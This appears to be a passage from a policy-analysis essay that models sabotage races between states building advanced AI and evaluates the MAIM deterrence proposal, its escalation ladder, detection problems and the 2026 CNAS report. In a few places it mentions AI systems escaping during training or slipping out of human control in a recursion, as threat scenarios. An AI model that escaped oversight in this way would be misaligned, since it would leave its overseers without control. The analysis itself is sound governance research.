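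The table gives the equilibrium for each state when V = 100, k = 5 and h = 0.01.

| Further loss D | Sabotage | Gross effort | Units of sabotage | Effective effort | Catastrophe risk | Net payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Impossible | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 | 24% | 24 |
| 0 | Possible | 21.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8% | 5 |
| 100 | Impossible | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 | 17% | 15 |
| 100 | Possible | 18.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6% | −1 |
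| 1,000 | Impossible | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4% | 3 |
| 1,000 | Possible | 10.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 3% | −22 |

Even when D is 0, the danger cuts each state's effort from 25 to 13.8, because a state would lose the prize in a catastrophe. Sabotage then lowers the risk from 24 to 8 per cent, but it also lowers each state's payoff from 24 to 5. The states sabotage about as much as they would without any danger, because the chance of a catastrophe also makes the prize less certain. The stronger motive to sabotage becomes visible only as D rises.

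Sabotage also makes the states race harder in this model, raising gross effort from 13.8 to 21.0 when D = 0. Each state expects its rival to ruin most of its work, so each unit of effort adds less danger and the state has less reason to hold back. An observer who judged the danger by gross effort would think sabotage had made things worse.

With D = 0, sabotage reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 16 percentage points but leaves the two states together about 38 worse off. The world as a whole gains only if a catastrophe would cause people outside the race a loss of more than about 240, or 2.4 times the prize. If each unit of effort were ten times less dangerous, that threshold would be about 1,150. Sabotage does less good as D rises, because states that fear the disaster already hold back and leave less risk for sabotage to remove. The threshold is about 320 when D is 100 and about 3,200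 when D is 1,000.

For a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, the outsiders' loss would exceed any of these thresholds. But if both states could enforce a limit of 4.2 units of effort, the risk would be the same 8 per cent, and each state would net about 42 instead of 5.

Sabotage is also much less wasteful when only one side can do it. With D = 0, one-sided sabotage lowers the risk to about 14 per cent, and the states' combined payoff falls only from 48 to 44. The saboteur nets 37 and the victim 8. This seems unlikely to last, since the victim would gain by hitting back as soon as it could, and mutual sabotage leaves each with 5.

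In the rows with negative payoffs, both states would be better off if neither raced, but neither can gain by dropping out alone. With D = 100, a state that stopped racing and only sabotaged its rival would expect to lose about 14. This situation resembles Tan's suicide region, except that the size of the disaster affects behaviour here, because a state's own restraint lowers the total risk.

In two models without sabotage, enough shared danger can stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose capabilities may run ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold, exposing both to a common disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race forever, and when it is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and a slower pace can be stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a frontrunner that is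 very likely to win may pause because it fears the catastrophe.

### How much risk the contest itself adds

If most of the danger came from the technology and little from the competition, damaging a competitor would do little more than postpone the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two sources of danger in a model of three AI laboratories. The model includes a prize and a catastrophe that would wipe out what every laboratory has at stake, but it doesn't include sabotage.

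The laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, with another 5 per cent going to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A slower laboratory learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed to the danger at that level for more months.

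Gan works out how much safety one more month of delay must buy before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the month is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of waiting. (The cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time.) A racing laboratory demands

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

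where N is the number of laboratories and r the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers this is about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Waiting accounts for 0.25 of them. Another 0.5 arises because two thirds of the danger a laboratory adds falls on the other two. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest, since a month's delay makes a rival more likely to win.

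As a result, the racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use almost none for capability research and take 69 months, and the probability is about 6 per cent. If the laboratories choose separately but speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the probability is 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

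That figure overstates what we can learn about the contest from the model. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent while the contest is still running, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap. Gan takes the assumed 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets κ so that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research, so the model can't show that a contest would make them do so. When he assumes a 25 per cent risk for the race instead, the common rule brings it to about 4 per cent and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent.

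Gan's results suggest that it matters a great deal whether an attack damages a competitor or removes it for good. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to almost nothing, the others slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent. Gan has voluntary restraint in mind, but an attack that kept one laboratory at that level would presumably have a similar effect. If only one laboratory remains, the contest term in the formula disappears and that laboratory slows to roughly the pace of the common rule. A state that permanently eliminated its only rival might therefore have good reason to become careful, but it would have to believe that the rival could not recover, and it would have to use its lead for safety.

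The contest also disappears in Gan's model if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule without sabotaging each other. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and hostile states are probably even less likely to share their findings than to agree on a limit.

### What can reverse the effect

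*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks, or threats of attack, can keep advanced developers from rushing ahead, and that AI is more likely to escape human control when development is fast and incautious. Both points are plausible, but an attack could also leave a project slower and less cautious. The illustrative model excludes this possibility because the danger in it depends only on effective effort.

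Suppose instead that the danger comes from gross effort, for example because a system could escape during training before a saboteur ruins it. With D = 0, each state puts 13.8 units of effort into racing and carries out 2.8 units of sabotage. The risk is 24 per cent, exactly the same as without sabotage, and each state's payoff falls from 24 to about 10. If the states wrongly believe that sabotage makes their projects harmless, they raise their effort to 21.0, as in the table, and the true risk is 34 per cent.

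A disrupted project can also stay dangerous because its existing systems are still running. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that only developing new technology is dangerous, so a firm that stops can keep using what it has already built without further risk. Gan assumes that using a powerful system is dangerous every month it runs and that training a stronger one adds more danger, so a pause removes only the danger from training.

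Gan doesn't consider attacks, but his equations imply that the effect of one would depend heavily on what it stopped. A laboratory at full speed reaches the halfway point on his capability scale after about 15 months. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the remaining risk is about 65 per cent. An attack at that point that halted capability research for a year, while safety research went on, would reduce the risk to about 54 per cent. If the attack halted safety research too but left the existing systems running, the risk would rise to about 81 per cent. If it shut everything down for the year and work then resumed where it had stopped, the risk would still be about 65 per cent. These calculations assume that progress after the delay follows the original path.

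Saboteurs might also damage safety work by corrupting training data, which would make a system's behaviour harder to predict, or by tying up the staff who would otherwise have tested it. At the effort levels of the example without catastrophe, mutual sabotage divides effective effort by five, so it raises the risk of catastrophe if it makes each unit of progress more than five times as dangerous. This threshold is lower if the states already hold back out of fear. In the table, sabotage divides effective effort by about 3.3 when D is 0 and by only 1.6 when D is 1,000. States that take the disaster very seriously could therefore make the world more dangerous by doing fairly modest damage to each other's safety work.

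Damage to safety research may also speed up the race. When Gan reduces the productivity of safety research by a quarter, the risk rises from 75 to 86 per cent if the laboratories keep their pace. But a month of delay then adds less safety, so they race faster, and the risk reaches 89 per cent.

Sabotage also affects who wins. Suppose a careful leader has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it does, while a reckless follower has a 30 per cent chance of causing one if it finishes first. The total risk is 16 per cent. If the follower's attacks reduce the leader's chance of finishing first to 40 per cent, the risk rises to 22 per cent, unless the attacks also cause a delay that somebody uses to improve safety. In the theory of contests with three or more participants, sabotage tends to target the strongest, who need not be the most reckless.

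Sabotage may make a leader less careful even if it stays in front. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A leader with capability 0.9 whose rival scores 0.6 can choose a safety level of almost 0.3 and still win. If sabotage cuts the leader's capability to 0.7, it must keep its safety level below 0.1 to win, and the probability of a disaster rises from about 70 to about 90 per cent. Sabotage against the follower would have the opposite effect, because the leader could then choose a higher safety level and still win.

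The two views of the danger therefore imply different targets. In *Racing to Ruin*, only the leader's technology determines the risk, so attacking the follower does not directly improve safety, and attacking the leader helps only until the follower is in front. If the leader is at 10 and the follower at 8, halving the leader's progress reduces the danger by a fifth, since the follower is still at 8. In the illustrative model, where the danger depends on the sum of their progress, the same attack reduces it by more than a quarter. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Basing the danger on the leader alone seems reasonable if a catastrophe requires crossing some threshold of capability, while using the sum seems more reasonable if every project has its own chance of an accident.

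The victim may also rebuild in haste, which the illustrative model can't show because each state chooses only once. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An attack ends it for good half of the time, and otherwise the victim starts again with fewer precautions, which triples the risk to 30 per cent. The attack then raises the overall risk to 15 per cent. The victim could well rush if its chips survive the attack. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months even while research is at a standstill, so a laboratory has four times as much after a year's interruption. Its research can then go about twice as fast as before, which leaves half as much time to learn about safety at each level of capability.

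Destroying the chips avoids that problem, but reducing resources doesn't always reduce risk. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, depending on the number of firms. Taking resources away should have a similarly uncertain effect on that risk.

Sabotage can also do harm by encouraging secrecy. A state that fears attack has good reason to hide its project, and *Racing to Ruin* shows how this could keep a race going. When the disaster risk is high, each firm in the model wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If each sees immediately what the other does, both stop by a definite point. But if they learn of a stop too slowly, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. The same thing happens when the firms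 have too little trust that their rival is rational enough to stop. Better information doesn't always help, since a firm that can detect a stop quickly may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first. Even so, states that sabotage each other are likely to end up with little information about each other and little trust.

### Whether shared danger would end the sabotage

Philip Root is more hopeful about shared danger in his RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The one-shot game that leads to mutual sabotage is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

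The worked example without catastrophe has the same structure. Each state's racing effort is fixed at 25, and each state chooses between no sabotage and four units of sabotage. State 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 sabotages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 holds back | 25, 25 | −8, 38 |
| State 1 sabotages | 38, −8 | 5, 5 |

If state 2 holds back, state 1 gets 38 by sabotaging and 25 by holding back. If state 2 sabotages, state 1 gets 5 by sabotaging and −8 by holding back. So state 1 should sabotage in either case, and so should state 2.

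Root then adds three complications: destabilising "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each intensifies the competition and makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is unexpected, because repetition is the textbook way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state in the example answers any sabotage by sabotaging in every later round. Restraint is then stable as long as there is at least a 40 per cent chance of another round each time. But the victim must be able to retaliate. If one breakthrough or one successful strike could settle the rivalry, the prospect of later punishment would be a much weaker deterrent, which may be why repetition doesn't sustain cooperation in Root's analysis.

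Root's last extension includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to more actors. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation, whereas in the illustrative model shared danger strengthened the motive to sabotage. Both can be right, because a state that fears a rival's AI has more reason to sabotage it if that would make a disaster less likely, and less reason if the sabotage could itself cause one, for instance by damaging safety work or starting a war.

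The second case can be modeled in the table of payoffs by subtracting an expected loss of R from both states' payoffs whenever either one sabotages the other. A state that attacks a restrained rival then gets 38 − R instead of 38. Once R is more than about 13, it does better to hold back as well, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage remains one too, because a state whose rival attacks suffers the loss R whatever it does, and it still prefers the 5 − R from attacking to the −8 − R from holding back.

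Each state then wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, which creates a motive for pre-emption. With R = 20, attacking a rival that would have held back leaves a state about 7 worse off, while attacking one that was going to attack leaves it about 13 better off. The state should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of its rival attacking is more than about one in three. If R is 40, the threshold rises to two in three. A larger shared danger means each state must be more confident that its rival will attack before it attacks too, but a state that is certain its rival is about to attack still does better by attacking.

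## The threat to disable a rival's AI project as a deterrent

A threat of sabotage that deters a rival never has to be carried out, so it would avoid most of the waste in the models so far. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a deterrent of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return.

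MAIM combines a forecast with a proposal, and one can accept either without the other. The forecast is that states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, whether or not anyone plans for it. The proposal is to make the threat of sabotage clear and predictable enough that rivals hold back and the attacks don't happen.

### Why states would attack first

The forecast starts from what a rival could do if its project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. Promises would not help much, since they write that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful use.

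The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that a lead of a few months might not be enough for that, and the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, each generation building the next. A state that started one first could gain a very large lead before its rivals caught up.

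The recursion is also when a state is most likely to lose control of what it builds, because the systems would design their successors with little human oversight. Even the state's allies would have reason to worry. So a rival that sees a recursion begin has a motive to interfere whether it will succeed or go wrong.

A state also has the means to disable a rival's AI project, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. The most advanced projects need data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Defending against attacks in the near term would take a lot of time and effort, and would make the project less competitive. It is much harder to judge how much an attack would achieve.

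Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default situation because none of these steps requires a treaty or even an announcement. Spies already watch foreign technology, and military cyber units prepare attacks on rivals' systems even when little is at stake. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise reads the argument as a forecast that great powers will stop rivals by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs. ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence.)

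Critics such as the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but say it comes from the race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a good answer if states would attack anyway, but if they would otherwise do nothing, encouraging governments to plan and threaten attacks creates a new danger. Present behaviour doesn't show which is true. Large AI projects are going ahead in both countries, perhaps because nobody feels deterred, or perhaps because no project has yet come close enough to provoke an attack.

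Rehman and his colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that the threat is self-defence. They expect norms to shift as governments grasp the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may shift, but a norm helps to prevent retaliation only if the sabotaged government accepts it too, and a government that believes its own project is defensive probably will not accept it.

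### The escalation ladder

A state has several ways to interfere, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as an escalation ladder, a series of steps of increasing severity:

1. Espionage reveals how far a project has got but does no damage.
2. Covert sabotage damages the project while the attacker hides its part in it.
3. Overt cyberattack damages the project's computers or the systems they depend on, and the attacker makes little effort to hide.
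4. Physical attack destroys data centres or their supporting infrastructure.
5. Wider hostilities extend the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A threat to take a small step is more believable than a threat to bomb immediately, and it gives the builder a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the lower steps to communicate growing alarm. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, since the risk of losing a project discourages the builder no matter who causes the loss. These two ideas don't fit together very well. A ruined training run is a setback even if nobody knows who ruined it, but the attacker communicates nothing if the victim blames a software fault, and may do harm if the victim blames the wrong country.

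Physical attacks on data centres have a precedent. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and cutting power. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already started, and the centres provided cloud services to customers across the Middle East. The case shows that a state will target data centres in wartime, though it is weak evidence that one would start hostilities over an AI project.

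### When a builder would hold back

A builder, the state with the risky project, will compare the expected payoff of continuing with the payoff R of stopping short. Let q be the probability that its rival detects the project in time, w the probability that the rival is then willing to attack, and d the probability that the attack works. The builder gains G if it finishes the project and suffers damage L from any attack, successful or not.

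An attack comes with probability qw, and it stops the project with probability qwd. The builder therefore goes ahead if

(1 − qwd)G − qwL > R

Suppose G = 100, L = 20 and R = 40. If q, w and d are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, there is a 42 per cent chance that the project is attacked and a 21 per cent chance that an attack stops it. Going ahead is then worth 70.6 to the builder, compared with 40 for holding back, so the threat fails to deter. If the three probabilities are instead 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, going ahead is worth 19, and the builder holds back.

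The threat has to be strong in all three respects at once. If each probability is 0.75, the attack stops the project only 42 per cent of the time, and the builder expects a payoff of about 47 from going ahead. With these payoffs, three equal probabilities have to reach about 0.78 before the builder stops. A single low probability can also make the threat fail. If an attack works less than 40 per cent of the time, the builder goes ahead even when an attack is certain.

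R is easy to overlook, but it may matter most. Rehman and colleagues object that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as having it destroyed, because the state loses the programme either way. On this view, R and L are both 0 in the formula, so any chance of finishing makes it worth continuing. Even if an attack does 20 units of damage, a builder who continues under the strong threat is left with 19, compared with 0 for halting.

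For the threat to deter, the builder needs to keep something valuable by stopping short of superintelligence. This might be an ordinary AI industry and some confidence that its rival will stop too. *Against racing to AGI* assumes such a bargain when it contrasts mutual deterrence, which slows both sides, with racing, in which a state wants to slow only its adversary. A threat from a state that intends to finish its own superintelligence gives the builder much less reason to stop, because the builder would then face the dominance it feared.

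The threat deters the builder only if it also expects to be left alone when it holds back. Suppose the rival might attack a restrained builder anyway, by mistake or to get ahead, and the builder would then lose the whole value of restraint and suffer a further 20 in damage. If the chance of such an attack is above 35 per cent, restraint is worth less than 19, and the builder does better to go ahead even against the strong threat.

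Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that nothing will deter. Such a state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If its rivals concentrated their threats on recursion, it might choose a less risky method. And by refusing all negotiation while fortifying its data centres, it would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing and exposing a race that deterrence has failed to prevent, and knowing the state's intentions mainly helps a government justify an attack.

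### When a rival would carry out the threat

The rival's willingness, w, is the builder's guess about another decision. If an attack would avert a loss of X when it works, cost k to carry out, and lead with probability r to an escalation costing C, the rival gains by attacking only if

dX > k + rC

X includes both dangers in the case for MAIM. For example, a rival might think a project has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, in which case the rival would lose 1,000, and an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, in which case it would lose 100. If an attack would end the project for good, X is (0.2 × 1,000) + (0.8 × 100) = 280. If the attack would only delay the project, X could be much smaller.

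The table applies the condition to three steps of the ladder. The probabilities and costs are invented, but based on the plausible assumption that a more severe attack is more likely both to work and to escalate. The last three columns give the attacker's expected net gain, dX − k − rC, for different costs of escalation.

| Attack | d | k | r | C = 100 | C = 500 | C = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
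| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 | 52 | 44 | 14 |
| Overt cyberattack | 0.4 | 5 | 0.05 | 102 | 82 | 7 |
| Physical attack | 0.8 | 20 | 0.3 | 174 | 54 | −396 |

When escalation would cause only a small loss, the rival's best choice is a physical attack. If the loss would be 500, it prefers an overt cyberattack, and if it would be 2,000, it prefers covert sabotage.

In the earlier example, the builder has G = 100, L = 20 and R = 40. Assume the rival is certain to carry out whichever attack suits it best. If the builder expects a physical attack, going ahead is worth 0, so it holds back. If it expects a cyberattack, going ahead is worth 40, the same as restraint. If it expects covert sabotage, going ahead is worth 60, so it goes ahead. Between nuclear powers, where escalation could be extremely damaging, the attacks a rival would carry out may be too weak to deter the builder, and the builder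 may not believe threats of attacks strong enough to deter it. Repeated covert sabotage might deter better than a single attempt, and severe threats would be more believable if X, the rival's loss from a disaster, were larger. If the rival put that loss at 10,000 instead of 1,000, even the physical attack would be worthwhile for it at C = 2,000.

Beliefs about the technology affect a government's willingness to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is weak evidence, since nobody in an exercise bears the consequences of a war. But it does suggest that a builder can't infer its rival's willingness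 to attack from the facts of the project alone, because two governments could see the same data centre and reach opposite decisions, depending on which advisers they believe.

### Measures to keep the threat stable

Left to themselves, frightened states might attack early or misread each other. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree, or at least to settle informally, on some ground rules. Each changes one or more terms in the two conditions:

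- States would build large data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. This should lower the cost of escalation, C, which also makes an attack more believable.
- They would avoid hardening their projects, for example by burying or heavily shielding them. Hardening lowers d, and a rival that sees it begin has a reason to attack before it is finished.
- They would make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a builder knows what response to expect and doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.
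- They would tie the threat to especially dangerous activities, above all a recursion, and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. The builder then keeps more by holding back, which raises R.
- They would allow inspections, with AI systems doing part of the work, and use technical means to verify where advanced chips are. Inspection makes timely detection more likely and allows a restrained state to prove that it is restrained.

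Under the rule against hardening, a state has to leave its most valuable technology exposed to an adversary and trust the adversary to use that access only against a dangerous project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security must fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival states to observe the project and sabotage it. No government has an obvious way to achieve this, since a flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in a capable criminal group.

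If projects become hard to sabotage over a network, a rival loses its milder options for attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. In the table, a rival facing a C of 2,000 would not want to carry out any of the remaining attacks.

Inspection is the most attractive of the measures and probably the hardest to get. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage, rather than goodwill, would give governments a reason to open their projects to one another. They think it would also help to enforce a later agreement, because wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. This would be very valuable if it worked. In the earlier model with a shared danger, two states that could enforce a limit on their effort faced the same 8 per cent risk of catastrophe as under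 mutual sabotage, at a small fraction of the cost. But the threat of sabotage also gives each state a reason to hide its project, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Despite its similar name, MAIM differs greatly from mutual assured destruction (MAD). It works mainly by denial, whereas nuclear deterrence works by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They describe it as pre-emption, though most MAIM attacks would be preventive.

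Punishment can deter even when it is unlikely. Suppose the builder gains 100 by going ahead and 40 by holding back, and retaliation would cause the builder 1,000 units of damage without undoing the gain. In the first condition, d is then 0 and L is 1,000, so a 6 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to make the builder indifferent. Now suppose an attack does no damage beyond stopping the project, and works 80 per cent of the time. The builder holds back only if the chance of an attack is above 75 per cent. A threat of pure denial has to be much more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, which can deter even when there are serious doubts about whether a government would carry it out.

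A threat to disable a rival's AI project can be more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliating after a nuclear first strike doesn't bring anyone back, so the victim may have nothing to gain from it, and governments have gone to great lengths to convince each other that they would retaliate anyway. A state that disables an unfinished AI project can still prevent the harm it fears. If the second condition holds, carrying out the threat is in that state's own interest, and the rival can work this out.

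Nuclear deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both depend on vulnerability, but they require different things to be vulnerable. Each nuclear power protects its retaliatory weapons, for example by putting missiles on submarines, so that no first strike can destroy them all. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, which left their cities exposed. Under MAIM, the AI projects themselves must stay exposed, so a builder that protects its project removes its own reason to hold back, rather than securing its ability to retaliate.

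Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics judge MAIM by standards that belong to nuclear deterrence, such as reliable retaliation. They have a point, because a state that prevents an attack doesn't need to survive one first. They also give MAIM the more modest goal of holding off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. But the threat is no easier to sustain without the need for retaliation, because it then depends on early detection and an attack that works.

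The comparison with Iran is closer than the one with mutual assured destruction, and less reassuring. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so the threat alone had not been enough. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An AI builder with nuclear weapons can make escalation far more dangerous.

### From MIRI's scenarios to the CNAS report

Two months after the MAIM proposal, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, described a similar arrangement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They call it "Threat of Sabotage" and include it among four possible futures.

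Barnett and Scher rate the scenario's risk of war as high, the risk that humans lose control of AI as medium, and the risk of misuse as low. They give the same ratings for war and misuse to their scenario of an American national project to win the race, but rate its risk of losing control as high. They see it as an advantage that mutual threats need only limited cooperation. They also think rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's projects fairly easily at present, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

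MIRI would prefer a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, with the technical and legal means to enforce it. Barnett and Scher treat mutual threats mainly as something states should try to leave behind. They ask what would make that transition possible, such as believable promises of non-aggression or a plan to share AI's benefits, either of which would make restraint more valuable.

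By the end of 2025 the idea had become one side of a wider debate. That December, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described a split between those who want a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and those who want military pre-emption to stop anyone from building it. CNAS (2025) called this framing too simple and recommended humility, because no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

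CNAS returned to the subject on 27 August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes considers what the United States and China should do if AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive. He describes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He adds that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is gradual or hard to observe, which would be a problem for anyone planning to attack in the second phase.

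In one of the report's nine recommendations, Stokes urges US policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify measures as extreme as military strikes on Chinese data centres.

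The press made Stokes's proposal sound like a call for war. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, phrases it as an instruction. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes Stokes as offering to "simply bomb" the competition, but also quotes a milder passage on sabotage: "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, Stokes himself calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Officials taking part in an exercise might well decide against them.

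MAIM is meant to restrain both sides, whereas Stokes's report considers how one side could stop the other from building AGI first, a difference the headlines missed. Stokes also recommends that the United States keep its technology from aiding China's AI and prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it. These measures may be sensible for a government that expects to compete, but they give China little reason to hold back, since a restrained China could still face an American AGI. R would therefore be low in the builder's condition.

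Two of Stokes's other judgements weaken the case for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. That reduces X. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that Chinese AI work isn't focused on it the way Silicon Valley's is. A strike might therefore hit a project that wasn't trying to build AGI.

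The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha, 2026) quickly covered the report under a headline calling the idea reckless in the extreme, a charge the American arms analyst William Hartung had also made. Guancha objected in its summary that the proposal turns a hypothetical technology into a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure and pushes technological competition towards open war. This is a media reaction, not a statement of Chinese policy, but it shows how differently the targeted country can see a plan that its author considers a precaution.

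CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Hendrycks and Khoja point to American generals who have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Neither the talks nor the generals' warning is a threat against an AI project. But MAIM's clear escalation ladder would need a channel for talks, since two governments can hardly agree on what would provoke an attack if they have no regular way to discuss it.

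## Detecting a dangerous project in time and agreeing on what counts as one

A rival can't attack a project it doesn't know about, so MAIM depends on q, the chance that the rival detects a dangerous project in time. In the earlier example of a strong threat, the rival is willing to attack with probability 0.9 and an attack works with probability 0.8. Going ahead is worth 100 − 90q to the builder and holding back is worth 40, so the builder holds back only if it believes q is above two thirds.

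### What an outsider can see

Data centres and their power sources are relatively easy to detect because, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, they are visible physical infrastructure. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, says states should watch data centres, chips and computing power, but argues that new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less money and infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

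A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a sense of how much could change inside a building that looks the same. It makes the pace of software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. If better AI quadruples the labour and the company adds no chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Tadepalli argues that a company in this position would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power too, which a rival would have a better chance of noticing.

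Events in 2026 suggest that AI progress can stay hidden from the public for months. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. On 22 November, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its loss figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The public learned of the acceleration about nine months late, and only because OpenAI chose to publish. A foreign intelligence service may have known sooner, but it could not have repeated the measurement without both the models and the private OpenAI code used to test them.

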